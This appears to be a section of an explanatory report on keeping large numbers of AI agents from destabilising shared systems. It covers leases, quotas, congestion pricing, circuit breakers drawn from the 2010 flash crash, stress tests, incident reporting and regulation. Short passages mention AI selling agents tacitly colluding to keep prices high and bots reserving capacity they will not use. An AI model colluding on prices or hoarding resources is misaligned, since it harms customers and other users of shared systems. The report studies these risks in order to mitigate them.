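A reservation service allocates capacity directly. An agent requests a server, a file or a time slot and receives a lease, a lock that expires unless the agent renews it, so a crashed agent can't block the others forever. But a slow agent might resume work after its lease has expired, so engineers number the leases. If agent A has lease 33 and agent B later receives lease 34, the resource rejects any late change from A. A similar check would have prevented the empty record in the AWS outage.

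Locks also slow agents down, as Cursor found. Agents may also reserve more than they need, like the bots in the hypothetical restaurant example that make bookings they won't use. A deposit would discourage this. When the agents belong to different companies, the harder problem is deciding who runs the service, because an operator with its own agents could favour them.

Channels that help agents share capacity can also help sellers keep prices high, as Anthropic's selling agents did. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes both herding and tacit collusion among agents trading electricity, though only in a constructed scenario. A service could reveal less to competitors by collecting requests privately and publishing only the total, but its operator would still see every request.

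### Quotas, congestion charges and speed limits

Quotas have to be set per owner, not per agent, because otherwise an owner could double its share by starting a second agent. Quotas also waste capacity when some owners don't use theirs. A congestion charge avoids this waste because the price changes with demand, like the coordinator's price for steam.

Since August 2021, Ethereum, a blockchain that many automated programs use, has charged a base fee that rises with congestion. After each batch of transactions, the fee rises by up to 12.5% if the batch was larger than a target size and falls by up to 12.5% if it was smaller. If every batch is full, the fee more than triples in ten batches, or about two minutes. The network destroys the fee instead of paying it to the operators who assemble the batches, because they could otherwise profit from congestion. A cloud provider that kept the proceeds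 of a similar charge could profit in the same way. Congestion charges also favour agents whose owners have more money.

Rate limits can reduce wasteful competition. A limit of one request per second would have cut the traffic of the busiest agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment by about 97%, but agents would still have gained by sending a request at exactly the right moment.

In 2015, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed to remedy a similar race on stock exchanges by collecting orders and processing them together at fixed, very short intervals. A job queue could likewise collect requests for one second and then draw lots among the owners. Agents would gain nothing by asking more often, and they would have a common clock.

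Slowing agents down doesn't help if they still all respond at the same time and just as strongly, and it makes the system less stable if they act on measurements taken before the delay.

### Circuit breakers and the flash crash of 2010

Stock exchanges have the longest experience stopping automated agents that destabilize a shared system. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already fallen by more than 4% dropped another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. US regulators explained the event in a joint report that September. An investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

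High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. As a rough illustration, suppose each contract it sold changed hands m times in the next minute. Any increase in its sales would then multiply by 0.09m per minute. The increase would die out at m = 5 but keep growing if m were above about 11. During one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

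At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover, although the selling program continued until about 2:51. The pause helped, probably by giving buyers time to return.

Many individual shares had no comparable pause, and some kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. This comparison supports short pauses, but it covers only one afternoon and is between different markets.

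US exchanges now have two main safeguards:

- Shares in large companies normally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the preceding five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.
- The whole market normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20%, it closes until the next day.

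The 7% halt occurred on four days in March 2020.

Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US markets paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to value funds that held the paused shares. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts triggered by moves of 5% and 7%, then suspended them after four trading days. The market had closed early on two of those days, and traders seem to have rushed to sell before a halt stopped them.

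A pause also leaves the agents' goals and decision rules unchanged. If a thousand agents wait five minutes and then send all their postponed requests at once, they may overload the service again. Exchanges reopen with an auction that sets one price for the accumulated orders, but a cloud service would have to admit requests gradually, as AWS's engineers did.

Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash, but a deleted database can't be recovered without a backup. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, study such irreversible events in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They prove that in their model, monitoring and circuit breakers don't change the probability of such an event, and only measures taken beforehand do. They assume that these controls can't intercept the irreversible action, so the result doesn't apply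 where a lock can block a deletion until someone approves it.

### Gradual rollout and tests of many agents

An operator who controls how many agents are active can look for overshooting before it becomes dangerous. In the earlier example of agents correcting a power imbalance, an operator who added five agents at a time would see the imbalance begin to change sign at 15 agents, before reaching the 20 at which it would oscillate endlessly.

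Software companies already release updates to a small share of users first, but this mainly reveals errors in the update itself, which can appear with any number of users. Gradual release also offers less protection when several companies expand at once, or when a developer replaces the model behind thousands of agents overnight. And it won't reveal a failure that needs a trigger, such as a retry storm, if nothing triggers it during the rollout.

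Tests that run many agents together can include such triggers. Reid and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the remaining research gaps. One possible model is an exercise that the Bank of England ran in 2023 and 2024. It asked roughly 50 financial firms how they would respond to the same severe shock, combined their answers and then held a second round that took those responses into account. A test of AI agents could run the agents themselves, varying the number of agents, the delays and the mix of models.

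UK authorities have not announced such a test, though the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests for the financial sector in January 2026. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering the idea. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gave its Financial Policy Committee's views. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, and warned that autonomous AI could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash.

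Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include threats from advanced AI. The test examines how firms would cope with sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption, so a firm could pass it even if its trading agents would sell at the same moment as other firms' agents.

Firms may object to a population test because they would have to hand over agents that contain their trading strategies. The results would also go out of date whenever a developer updated a widely used model.

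### Reporting incidents

Researchers found the 21 metastable failures discussed earlier because companies had published incident reports. AI agents need similar reporting, but current definitions of an incident may exclude the relevant failures. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies or controls. That definition probably doesn't cover a thousand agents overloading a service while each follows its instructions.

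The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible, which would exclude many outages. In the United States, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among areas for future work.

One company's report may not be enough to explain an interaction among many companies. Investigators needed almost five months to reconstruct the flash crash. In 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the creation of a database that gives investigators synchronized time stamps for orders and identifiers that link them to customers. The database raised privacy objections, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring firms to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

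### Rules in force and recommendations

Most binding rules on correlated automated behaviour predate AI agents. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, for example, require firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once and to test their systems at twice their recent peak message volume. Exchanges must be able to slow orders down and halt trading. But each firm tests only its own systems, so every system could pass and the systems could still destabilize the market together.

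US bank supervisors are starting to address AI agents specifically. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including agents. It covers human oversight, testing and dependence on outside suppliers.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US trading halts and price limits | In force for people and programs |
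| EU rules on algorithmic trading | In force |
| Random delays for UK vehicle chargers | In force |
| Incident reports under the EU's AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models |
| OCC framework | Guidance for bank examiners |
| Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Voluntary, in progress |
| AI threats in the Bank of England's resilience test | Planned for 2027 |
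| Agent Identity Registry | Proposal |

Nagaraj and Lee want to limit shared dependence on any single foundation model. Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more at once is below one in ten million. If they all come from the same flaw in a shared model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 agents fail together, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it. (Nagaraj and Lee's own figures are also only illustrative.)

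However, models from different developers can behave alike. In the server experiment, four models from two companies each sent nearly every job to the same server, so limiting each developer's share of the agents would not have prevented the crowding. Such a limit could also force some users to accept a weaker model.

Regulators also have to decide who is responsible. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation assumes a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activities. An AI agent's developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, and the customer knows the task but may not know the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and give developers and integrators duties that match their knowledge and control. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents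 from hundreds of unrelated firms all work as intended and the system becomes unstable only because there are so many of them.
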